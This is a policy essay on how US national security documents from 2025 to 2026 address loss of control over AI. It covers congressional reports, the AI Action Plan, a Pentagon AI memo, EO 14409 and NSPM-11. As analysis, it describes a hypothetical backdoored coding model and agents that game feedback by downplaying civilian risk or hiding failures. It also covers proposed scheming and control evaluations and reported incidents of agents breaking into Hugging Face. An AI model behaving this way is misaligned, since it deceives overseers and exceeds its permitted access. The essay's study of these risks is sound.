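The first four findings in the report, as published by the House Homeland Security Committee, concern commerce and theft. They are that American companies already use Chinese models widely, that the models are cheap and nearly as good as the best, that much of their ability comes from copying American models, and that China is deliberately making other countries dependent on them. The fifth is that the risks are growing as the models improve, while the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

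This last finding concerns danger from the system itself, not only from the people who use it. Testers would approve a coding model that wrote excellent software in every test but inserted a subtle weakness whenever it detected that the customer was a power company. Safety researchers worry that a model from any country might learn the same behaviour in training.

The committees worried that developers who, in the chairmen's words, increasingly "answer to Beijing" might plant a hidden behaviour on purpose. That is a legitimate reason to be more suspicious of Chinese models, since the Chinese government might want to sabotage American companies and American developers mostly would not. But hidden behaviour could also arise by accident in any country's models, and a test that misses a planted flaw could easily miss an accidental one.

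The recommendations follow from blaming a rival, with headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". An American alternative would protect buyers against Chinese sabotage but not against an American model that had learned something its developers didn't intend. The recommendation headed "Know What Is Running" would help in both cases. None of the five findings mentions loss of control.

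The chairmen's most alarming example also shows that the danger depends little on which country a model comes from. An American developer had reported in September 2026 that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release. American developers had built this ability first. Zhipu made it freely available, and the chairmen noted that anyone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

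### A committee to study AGI

By then Congress had also ordered the Pentagon to study AGI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that negotiators from both chambers had put a similar body into the annual defence bill under a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The defence bill became law on 18 December 2025.

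The committee consists of senior defence officials and has three main jobs, which Lawfare, Emerging Technology Observatory and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that listed the provision among its policy wins, describe in similar terms:

- forecast how advanced AI will develop, including when AGI might arrive
- assess how far adversaries and competitors have got
- write policy on how the department should adopt and govern advanced AI and reduce its risks, including for systems approaching AGI

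The law required the Secretary of Defense to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and it requires the committee to meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. The Obama White House's 2016 plan to watch for milestones on the way to AGI set no such deadlines.

Planning for AGI has therefore reached the fourth level of the scale, with a named agency and a deadline, but it is unclear whether loss of control has. The Observatory summarises the relevant duty as analysing "AI risks", which could include loss of control. But the committee could also meet that duty by writing mostly about Chinese progress and stolen models, which are more familiar subjects for defence officials. The January report will be the first good evidence of which it chose.

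Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) suggests a more direct approach. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to add two kinds of test to the ones they already run before buying frontier AI. Scheming evaluations look for signs that a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Control evaluations check whether safeguards would hold even if the model did. Officials would set an acceptable failure rate in advance and compare the results with it.

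Setting the limit before testing matters because an agency that badly wants a new system will be tempted to accept any result. Choosing the number is still difficult, since a one percent failure rate may be fine for a model that summarises reports but far too high for one that can act inside a military network.

### Three bills in December 2026

The steering committee can shape only what the Pentagon does. Three proposals in Congress would regulate AI companies, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to the newsletter Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block any that are dangerous.

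Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The USCC wanted a similar permit for Chinese models, but the MONITOR Act would base the requirement on how advanced a model is rather than on its country of origin.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This liability comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything the USCC recommended in 2024 or 2025, because a model can take an unintended action without an enemy or criminal directing it. It would probably apply to an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would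 also cover much smaller accidents, including ones the developer stops within minutes.

The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Two years earlier, the commission had asked Congress to fund nearly the opposite. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

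## January 2025 to spring 2026: the race for dominance

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, the economy and people's wellbeing (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might hinder the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind those actions.

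Trump did not name China or any other rival in the order. In answer to Entman's questions, the problem is that America might lose its lead, the cause is mostly existing American policies that "act as barriers" to innovation, and the remedy is to remove them. Trump wanted AI free from "engineered social agendas", but he named no other danger from the technology.

The review arguably covered NSM-25, because Biden's order had called for the memorandum, but Trump left it in force until June 2026. For about seventeen months, US policy was to pursue dominance in AI while the memorandum still directed a government laboratory to test whether AI models could act maliciously on their own.

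### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name four months earlier, but the new American name includes neither word.

Renaming an institute does not necessarily change its work, and Britain's continued to research loss of control. The tasks the White House gave CAISI a month later are better evidence of what changed. They included testing frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, helping to write standards for secure data centres, helping to gather intelligence on foreign AI projects, and checking Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

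These jobs did not include two of the four tests in NSM-25: whether a model can carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, and whether it can build other dangerous models. CAISI could still run such tests, because the White House introduced its list of risks with "such as", but a small agency usually starts with the tasks its instructions name.

### *Winning the Race*

In January 2025, Trump ordered an AI plan, which the White House published later that year as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In the introduction, three of his advisers wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race.

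The comparison with the space race is a little misleading. That race had a finish line on the Moon, and the Soviet Union could lose it without much harm to anyone. The advisers said that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect most of the economic and military benefits. That is a contest for market share, which explains why so much of the plan is about data centres, electricity, exports and permits.

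A race for market share may also be less dangerous than the race to acquire AGI that Congress's China commission had proposed eight months earlier. A country can win customers with reliable products without building the most capable system imaginable before anyone knows how to control it. The White House did not mention AGI in the plan, though it did want America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world".

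One of the three general principles in America's AI Action Plan is to stop "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing American technology and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Those risks could include loss of control, but the plan assigns no one to monitor for it specifically.

The plan's measures on risk come with reasons, which show what its writers had in mind.

| Measure | Reason the White House gave | Meaning of control |
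|---|---|---|
| Research on interpretability and on "AI control systems" | Engineers often can't explain a model's output, so its behaviour is hard to predict and it is hard to use where lives are at stake | Operator control, judging by the reason; "control" has no definition |
| Research on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs meant to fool a model) | The same, and elsewhere the danger of "malicious inputs" | Capture by an adversary |
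| Tests of American frontier models | The models may help with cyberattacks and weapons, and they preview what adversaries will soon have | None of the five; the danger is misuse |
| Tests of adversaries' models | They may contain backdoors or behave maliciously inside American infrastructure | Capture by an adversary |
| Support for models that anyone can download | Start-ups can use them without depending on one provider | Supplier control |
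| Plans for responding to AI incidents | Systems may fail, and essential services have to keep running | None named |

The first row has attracted the most praise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* puts the research on interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan. That is a generous description of an entry that takes up about half a page of a plan of more than twenty pages and has no budget or deadline. But the White House did choose a serious organisation to lead the work, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds the Pentagon's most ambitious research.

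The White House also admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain even ordinary outputs. The NSCAI had treated unpredictability mainly as a problem at the edges of a system's competence.

It concluded from this that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence, and that research to make AI predictable will let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential". On this view, the danger is that the armed forces will miss out on the technology.

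Research meant to speed up adoption can often help prevent loss of control too. A tool that shows an engineer why a targeting system chose a truck could also show her that a model is hiding something. But the reason for the research affects what officials do with bad news. A result showing that nobody can yet control a class of models looks like a failed project if the goal is faster adoption, but it is a warning, and one of the most valuable possible findings, if the goal is to prevent loss of control.

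The word "control" is ambiguous too. It may come from AI safety research, where it refers to safeguards like those that the control team at Britain's institute designs. But the same entry also calls for a hackathon to test systems for "use control", a nuclear weapons engineering term for letting authorised people use a weapon and preventing anyone else from doing so. In that sense, control means protection against capture by an adversary. An official carrying out the entry could reasonably choose either meaning.

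The White House justified testing American frontier models on the grounds that, because America leads, the risks in them are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have. If an American model can design a pathogen, a Chinese one may be able to do so next year. This is a sensible use of the tests, but it treats American models as evidence about other countries' weapons. The plan asks CAISI to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but leaves any hidden behaviour in American models to be found under the general heading of security vulnerabilities.

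Two of the plan's other recommendations could make loss of control more likely. The first is that the Pentagon should list tasks to automate and, after successfully automating one, "strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. After a few years, the staff who knew how to do the job by hand will have moved on. This is how the passive kind of loss of control would happen in a bureaucracy, through a series of individually sensible decisions. The second, support for downloadable models, has a similar drawback. Users of these models don't have to depend on their suppliers, but, as participants at Bletchley Park pointed out, nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

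On the four-level scale, the plan falls short of naming loss of control. It assigns its research programme to a named agency but sets no date, and the programme's stated purpose is operator control. Still, the plan is more useful against loss of control than its title suggests, and more so than the order that produced it.

### AI in the 2025 National Security Strategy

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) has no section on AI and mentions it briefly in a few places. One of its five "core, vital national interests" abroad is that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward". According to the strategy, cheap energy will help keep America's advantage in AI, and AI is among the fields, along with quantum computing and autonomous systems, that "will decide the future of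 military power".

The strategy barely mentions AI and spends far more words on migration and trade. But Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as National Power*, argued that the White House had built AI "into the architecture of national power" and no longer treated it as an ethical problem or something to regulate. Al Majalla's *The NSS reflects the growing utility of technology* likewise described a growing belief in Washington that algorithms and innovation would matter more than aircraft carriers.

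Both readings are accurate but incomplete. The mentions are few, but one is in a list of only five interests that the White House said it would put above all others. Wu's point about what has disappeared seems more important. In the passages on AI, the White House treated it as something a country has more or less of, like oil, and mentioned no danger from it, whether accident, misuse or loss of control.

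The word "control" appears often in the strategy. The White House wanted "full control over our borders", control of supply chains, and no foreign control of strategic assets in the Americas.

The strategy is also in some tension with Executive Order 14179, which seeks global dominance in AI. In the strategy, the White House rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and said it would prevent others from dominating. American officials would presumably answer that AI dominance means leading a market. That may not reassure a Chinese official who reads that AI will decide the future of military power and that America wants global dominance in it.

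It is unclear how much the strategy will shape policy. One scholar, in a collection of responses from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, thought the strategy "just as likely to be forgotten as to be seen as foundational", partly because few officials had a say in writing it. The Pentagon's AI plans, which came out weeks later, included orders and deadlines.

### "Imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed a six-page AI strategy, one of three memoranda that day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) described the agenda set by the memoranda and a speech three days later as one of "wartime speed".

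The Department of War (2026) memorandum is mostly a list of orders:

- Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" must show a first demonstration within six months. One puts leading AI models in the hands of three million staff. Another develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it.
- The armed forces must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a main criterion for buying them.
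- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly with the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that a company's own usage policy can't restrict the armed forces. This demand was soon at the centre of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

Hegseth justified the hurry in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins". Military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, he wrote, and the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

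Hegseth never defined "alignment". Most readers with a technical background would take it in the AI researchers' sense, which concerns a system's goals. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and Hegseth used it that way twice elsewhere in the memorandum, writing that his orders were "aligned with" the Action Plan and that existing guidance must "align" with those orders. On that reading, he meant only that staff shouldn't wait for every office to agree. The technical meaning seems somewhat likelier in a strategy about AI models, and it needs testing because some officials will apply it whatever Hegseth meant.

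#### The case for speed

Hegseth stated the argument in one sentence, but his other instructions suggest the rest. Armies learn to use AI by using it, so the side that fields systems first also improves them first. He wanted operators to give feedback "within days not years" and updates to arrive faster than an enemy could adapt. No AI is perfectly aligned, so a department that waits for perfect alignment will never field a system. Meanwhile, a rival that accepts flaws will gain an advantage, and soldiers may die because they lacked a tool that was good enough.

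Much of this is right. Armies have always fielded imperfect weapons, and a slow bureaucracy causes deaths that no accident report records. Most of the department's three million staff will use AI to summarise documents and draft emails. If that AI flatters its users or pads its reports, it is imperfectly aligned, but the department would be foolish to ban it for that reason.

The phrase "fast enough" is hard to argue against, but it implies that the department already knows the right speed, which someone worried about alignment would dispute.

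#### Which failures the argument covers

Hegseth's comparison works best for failures that people notice quickly and can undo cheaply. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts learns to order too many because its developers scored it on avoiding shortages. A sergeant reports that the warehouse is full, and engineers change the scoring. The department loses some money but learns from the mistake. For failures like this, fielding the system early is probably better than testing it for another year.

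Feedback within days works less well when the failure is hard to see. An agent that helps plan strikes might learn that commanders approve its plans more often when it plays down the risk to civilians. Its approval rate would rise, and so would its score on any measure of use. The feedback won't catch this, because the agent learned to do it from that feedback.

If a model gives a bad answer to one question in ten thousand, and three million people each ask it one question a day, it gives 300 bad answers a day. A large organisation can absorb 300 unrelated mistakes, but every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so the mistakes may all be in the same direction. In a crisis, they may also happen at about the same time.

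The argument fails altogether for two kinds of disaster, the first of which is unintended escalation. Hegseth weighed America's risk of being slow against its risk of using a faulty system, as if a faulty system would harm only the country using it. An accidental war would hurt both countries. The NSCAI otherwise urged speed in its 2021 report, but it warned that faster systems leave people less time to stop escalation.

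The other is loss of control in the strict sense. Losing a race to a rival is terrible but leaves somebody in charge, and losers sometimes recover. If nobody can regain control of a system, being first to field it was no advantage, and the department cannot learn from the mistake and issue an update. Very few people think the models available in January 2026 could have caused such a disaster, so this was no reason to keep chatbots away from clerks. But Hegseth wrote the rule without an upper limit, so it also applies to whatever companies release next, within 30 days of release.

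A better rule would vary by system. The NSCAI had asked how much confidence is enough for each use, and Biden's 2024 framework told agencies to weigh benefits against risks for each one. Hegseth instead made that comparison in advance for all uses.

#### Who would notice if it were wrong

The memorandum also makes it hard to check whether the comparison holds. Hegseth ordered measurements of "deployment velocity", cycle time, usage and effect on missions, and monthly reports that rank projects by speed and impact. He did not order a count of failures in the public text, and he described the classified annex as covering special projects to accelerate.

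He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate. Testing is the main way the department learns about alignment before a system is in use, though it can be slow and pointless, and he may have meant only the worst of it. The new board can also waive non-statutory requirements. On a literal reading, that could include parts of Directive 3000.09 and the five ethical principles, which are department policy, not statutes. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, and lawyers might insist on that one.

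Hegseth's section "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" covered models with ideological "tuning" and companies' usage policies. In 2020, "responsible" had meant that staff use judgement and remain answerable for what their AI does. Hegseth didn't repeal that principle, but he told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

This is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan. The White House plan, released in July 2025, said that unpredictable AI was hard to use in war and that the country should therefore fund research to make it predictable. Six months later, without any announced breakthrough, Hegseth told the department to go ahead anyway.

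### The annual threat assessments, 2023 to 2026

The intelligence agencies publish an assessment of global threats every spring, and what they wrote about AI changed a good deal over four years.

In 2023, the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms and prevent dangerous outcomes, but they did not name an enemy.

In 2024, US intelligence agencies described AI as "moving into its industrial age", with large economic benefits and disruption to come, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which compares three years of assessments. The agencies thought AI might help rivals develop chemical weapons and new military materials, and they expected governments to use generative AI to repress critics abroad. At that year's hearing, officials talked mostly about fake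 content and election interference.

China became the central concern in 2025. In its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* that year, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It also judged that the Chinese armed forces probably planned to use language models to deceive, create fake news and support cyberattacks. ODNI arranged the assessment "by actor or perpetrator", with criminals and terrorists first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which left no natural place for a danger without a perpetrator.

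AI became much more prominent in the 2026 assessment. The agencies called it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and reported that armed forces had used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, as Defense One noted. According to Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, the assessment's technology section treated AI as a force that reshapes competition among all countries at once. The agencies also warned that AI needs careful engineering to reduce the dangers of autonomy before it is widely deployed.

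The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, came closer to describing loss of control when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. In her prepared remarks, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she said it would be critical for people to stay in control of how AI is used and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

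The first half of this statement uses the usual tool framing. In the second half, the machines themselves are the threat. That could describe an enemy's autonomous drones or an AI that nobody commands. But Gabbard spoke of "humans" remaining in control, not Americans or commanders, which would be a strange way to talk about an enemy's drones. The remark is a passing mention, the second level of the scale, and is vaguer than the warning from the head of MI5 five months earlier.

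Small changes between the prepared and delivered versions of Gabbard's speech suggest that someone thought about the passage on AI risk. The prepared text said AI adoption posed risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", which looks like a slip for "does not". *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) drops the clause about China and calls the risks "serious", so the danger from AI adoption no longer depended on which country was ahead. It keeps the sentence about human control word for word.

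The assessments' omissions are hard to interpret because the agencies concentrate on threats "primarily during the next year", as both the 2025 edition and ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) explain. Someone who expects loss of control over AI in five years could reasonably leave it out.

Politics also affects what these documents cover. Disinformation, the main AI worry of 2024, had almost vanished from them by 2026, although China and Russia were still producing fake content. Defense One pointed out that the administration had been dismantling programmes against disinformation in the meantime. If a danger that officials described in detail two years earlier can drop out, we can infer very little from the absence of a more speculative one.

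In their March threat assessment, the agencies called for careful engineering before wide deployment. Hegseth's January memorandum had listed testing among the obstacles to remove and, unlike the assessment, it contained orders.

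## June to December 2026: a new memorandum and a new official name for AI

In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that can hack and a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He still wanted to move quickly on AI, but Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, found restraints in both documents that the administration had avoided in 2025. Klare attributed them largely to a quarrel between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, and to an AI model's worrying ability to find flaws in software.

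### The dispute with Anthropic

In January, Hegseth had ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". In contract talks in February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth answered that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its AI, and he declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Klare describes as essentially a bar on federal contracts. The Pentagon turned to other companies, but many agencies kept using Claude, and by September the dispute was in federal court.

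Hegseth had a good argument. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander planning an operation needs to know that the supplier won't add new conditions to his software next month. Anthropic's side has a good argument too. A lawful use can still be a bad use of a particular product. "Lawful" is also a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because the main American rules on them are in a Pentagon directive that the Secretary can rewrite.

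The underlying question is whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress should draw the line. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to do more. Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

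### Claude Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Klare describes it as highly proficient at detecting flaws in existing code, which can help defenders fix software and attackers break into it.

Restricting one model could only delay the spread of its abilities. Klare reports that AI experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or soon would. By September an American developer was making a similar claim about a Chinese model that anyone could download.

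Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the order was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

Much of the order is about repairing the government's own defences, with 30-day deadlines. Trump told the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to prioritise cyber defence. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share information about software flaws and coordinate fixes. He also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI tools for cyber defence.

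Section 3 deals with the models. Officials had 60 days to produce two things:

- **A classified benchmark** of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above it.
- **A voluntary framework** for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

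Suppose a company suspects that its new model can hack at an expert level. It asks the government to check, and the government runs the secret benchmark and finds that the model is over the threshold. The company hands the model over under a confidentiality agreement. For up to a month, officials can use the model to look for security holes in American systems before anyone else does. Selected partners, such as power companies, then get early access, and everyone else gets access later.

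This is a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but it depends on the company's goodwill, because a company that never asks breaks no rule. The order also gave officials no way to stop a release they thought reckless, since Trump added that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Anthropic launched a model of the same class as Mythos for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026). The framework wasn't due until 1 August, and was presumably the evaluation framework that the White House announced that month but did not publish.

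Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on the test questions, and it avoids giving attackers a list of useful techniques. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is in the right place. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that hacks well. It may still be the right agency, since few others have the expertise.

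#### Which danger the order addresses

The order is about people who use AI to attack computers. Trump wanted to harden American systems against "external threats", and he told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. The Congressional Research Service summarised the order as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. Both descriptions treat AI as a tool, and the order does not address loss of control.

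Klare lists "rogue behavior" by advanced models, which had got around limits that people set on them, among the reasons the administration changed its mind. Officials may have discussed this, but the order does not mention it. The order is poorly suited to that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents did what the order is meant to prevent. No criminal had sent them, and it is unclear whom a prosecutor would charge.

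The benchmark could still help with loss of control, because an AI that can break into other computers has more ways to escape the one it runs on. But a model that deceives its testers or can build a dangerous successor would not count as covered if it were only a mediocre hacker. In 2024 Biden asked a civilian institute to look at autonomous behaviour as well as hacking and weapons, but Trump's order kept only hacking.

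### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced Biden's. The White House blamed "previous administrations" for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. It also accused America's competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The public text uses the phrase "human oversight" only there, so it describes only America's competitors as neglecting oversight.

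Trump set out four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** agencies use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and build or customise their own where security or the mission requires it.
- **Assurance:** the AI that agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", agencies must test it, and no outsider may be able to take it away from them.
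- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for this.

The assurance pillar is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's January strategy, which listed testing among the "blockers" to eliminate. Trump's memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and it outranks Hegseth's strategy. But Hegseth also wanted to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their release, and Trump told agencies to close the gap between the models the public has and the models their own staff have. If proper testing takes three months, either the testers or the officials pushing for fast deployment will have to give way, and the memorandum doesn't specify which.

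#### Steerability and controllability

The White House defined each quality it asked for. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended use. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. Steerability means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives.

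Steerability is the closest the memorandum comes to alignment. The words "internal behavior" suggest that officials care about what happens inside a model as well as what it outputs. An official who took those words seriously would want to know whether training had given a model its intended objectives or only taught it to act as if it had them. But the definition requires only an ability to shape behaviour, so a developer could meet it without being able to check that the shaping worked. It also doesn't specify whose objectives they are, so a model that anyone could steer, including a thief, would qualify.

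Controllability requires less than the Pentagon's governability, because "corrective action as needed" could mean a software update rather than a shutdown. An official who watches operation and outcomes would also be satisfied with a cleaning robot that hides its messes, because the outcomes look fine.

Nguyen reads the standard more generously, arguing that in practice it requires agencies to secure and test a system before they use it, monitor it in operation, and be able to cut it off as soon as it misbehaves. That would be a good standard for ordinary military software. But it covers only AI that the government adopts, and people seem at least as likely to lose control of a model inside the company training it.

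Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable "in fulfillment of mission requirements". That wording leaves little room for studying whether people could control systems much more capable than today's, since no current mission requires such research. The vocabulary is better than in the 2025 Action Plan, which left "control" undefined, but the Action Plan at least named an agency to lead the work.

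### What changed from NSM-25

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework of banned and high-impact uses that Biden published with it.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | "Strategic competitors", none named | "Adversaries and strategic competitors", none named |
| Harm without an enemy | A warning that harm could occur "without malicious intent" | No such warning, but adopted AI must be steerable and controllable |
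| Tests of companies' models before release | Voluntary tests by a civilian institute, including two on autonomous behaviour and on building dangerous models | None; Executive Order 14409 covers hacking only |
| Tests of the government's own AI | Each agency tests its high-impact uses | Standard methods from the Secretary of War, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Forbidden uses | Nine, including removing people from nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
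| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | A new version of the directive, then a review every year |
| Suppliers | A way to share information about a contractor's unsafe AI | No supplier may be able to disable or alter a system |
| Other countries | A strategy to promote international norms | More intelligence on foreign AI, and a strategy to share the findings with allies |

Trump's public text doesn't contain the word "nuclear". Biden's ban, listed in the nuclear row, may survive in the classified annex or in the Pentagon's own nuclear policy, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that Trump wants software to launch missiles. But Biden published his ban, so foreign governments could read it, and a secret rule can't reassure them in the same way.

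The White House defined "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. The term appears nowhere else in the public text, perhaps because an order that used it was cut from an earlier draft or moved to the annex. The definition would not cover an AI that performs very well at something nobody wanted it to do.

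Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had sued the NSCAI for access to its meetings, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Horowitz found "more continuity than change", because both presidents wanted a human chain of command to be responsible for military AI. Klare thought the administration had become more cautious.

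Klare and Horowitz disagree partly because they compare NSPM-11 with different policies. Klare observed that it is more careful than Trump's 2025 policies, and Horowitz observed that it matches NSM-25 on who should answer for military AI. The change from NSM-25 is larger on loss of control. Biden had asked a government laboratory to find out whether new models could act maliciously on their own, and Trump cancelled the request without replacing it. Horowitz worries more about trust, because a policy that relies on accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that this White House does.

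### If a supplier can't switch it off

Under the assurance pillar, suppliers must not be able to disable an AI system that American personnel depend on, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Nguyen calls this a ban on "kill switches". He reads the approval condition as covering both disabling and modifying, so a company could keep a switch if the government agreed to each use. The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which the condition applies only to modifications and a company may not have a switch at all.

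Either way, the rule can delay fixes to a faulty model. For example, a developer might learn on a Friday night that its model invents details when it summarises very long documents. It could send its business customers a fix within the hour, but if the Air Force used the same model for intelligence reports, an official would have to approve the change first. If that official were away until Monday, analysts would spend the weekend using a model that the developer knew was faulty.

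If a model behaves strangely for one user in a million, the developer is also the most likely to spot the pattern, because it serves every customer. In a loss of control, every independent way to stop the system is valuable, particularly if the people using it don't believe anything is wrong or have reasons to leave it on.

There are strong arguments on the other side. An enemy who stole a company's kill switch could use it on the first day of a war, so the switch gives adversaries a way to capture the system. Staff, investors or a foreign government might also put pressure on the company. Unapproved updates also undermine testing. If the Air Force spends months testing one version and the supplier quietly replaces it, the Air Force can no longer learn much from the results about the model in use. For the same reason, Directive 3000.09 already requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms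 change substantially.

The developer's switch may not help much, because the company usually can't see what its model is doing on a classified network and would have little idea when to use it. Military operators keep their own power to shut the system down.

The ban seems reasonable for ordinary faults, provided that suppliers must report problems at once and an official can approve a fix at any hour. The public text of NSPM-11 requires neither. Its order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, for testing and other purposes, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. But a company that thinks its model is unsafe for some task now has a reason to keep quiet, because refusing the task might look like the start of a "pattern of conduct".

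### The documents NSPM-11 called for

Four of the documents that Trump ordered could do more about control than the memorandum itself:

| Document | Who had to produce it | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| New version of Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of War | 3 September 2026 |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September 2026 |
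| Joint strategy on AI risk | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence and NSA director | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard testing methods | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

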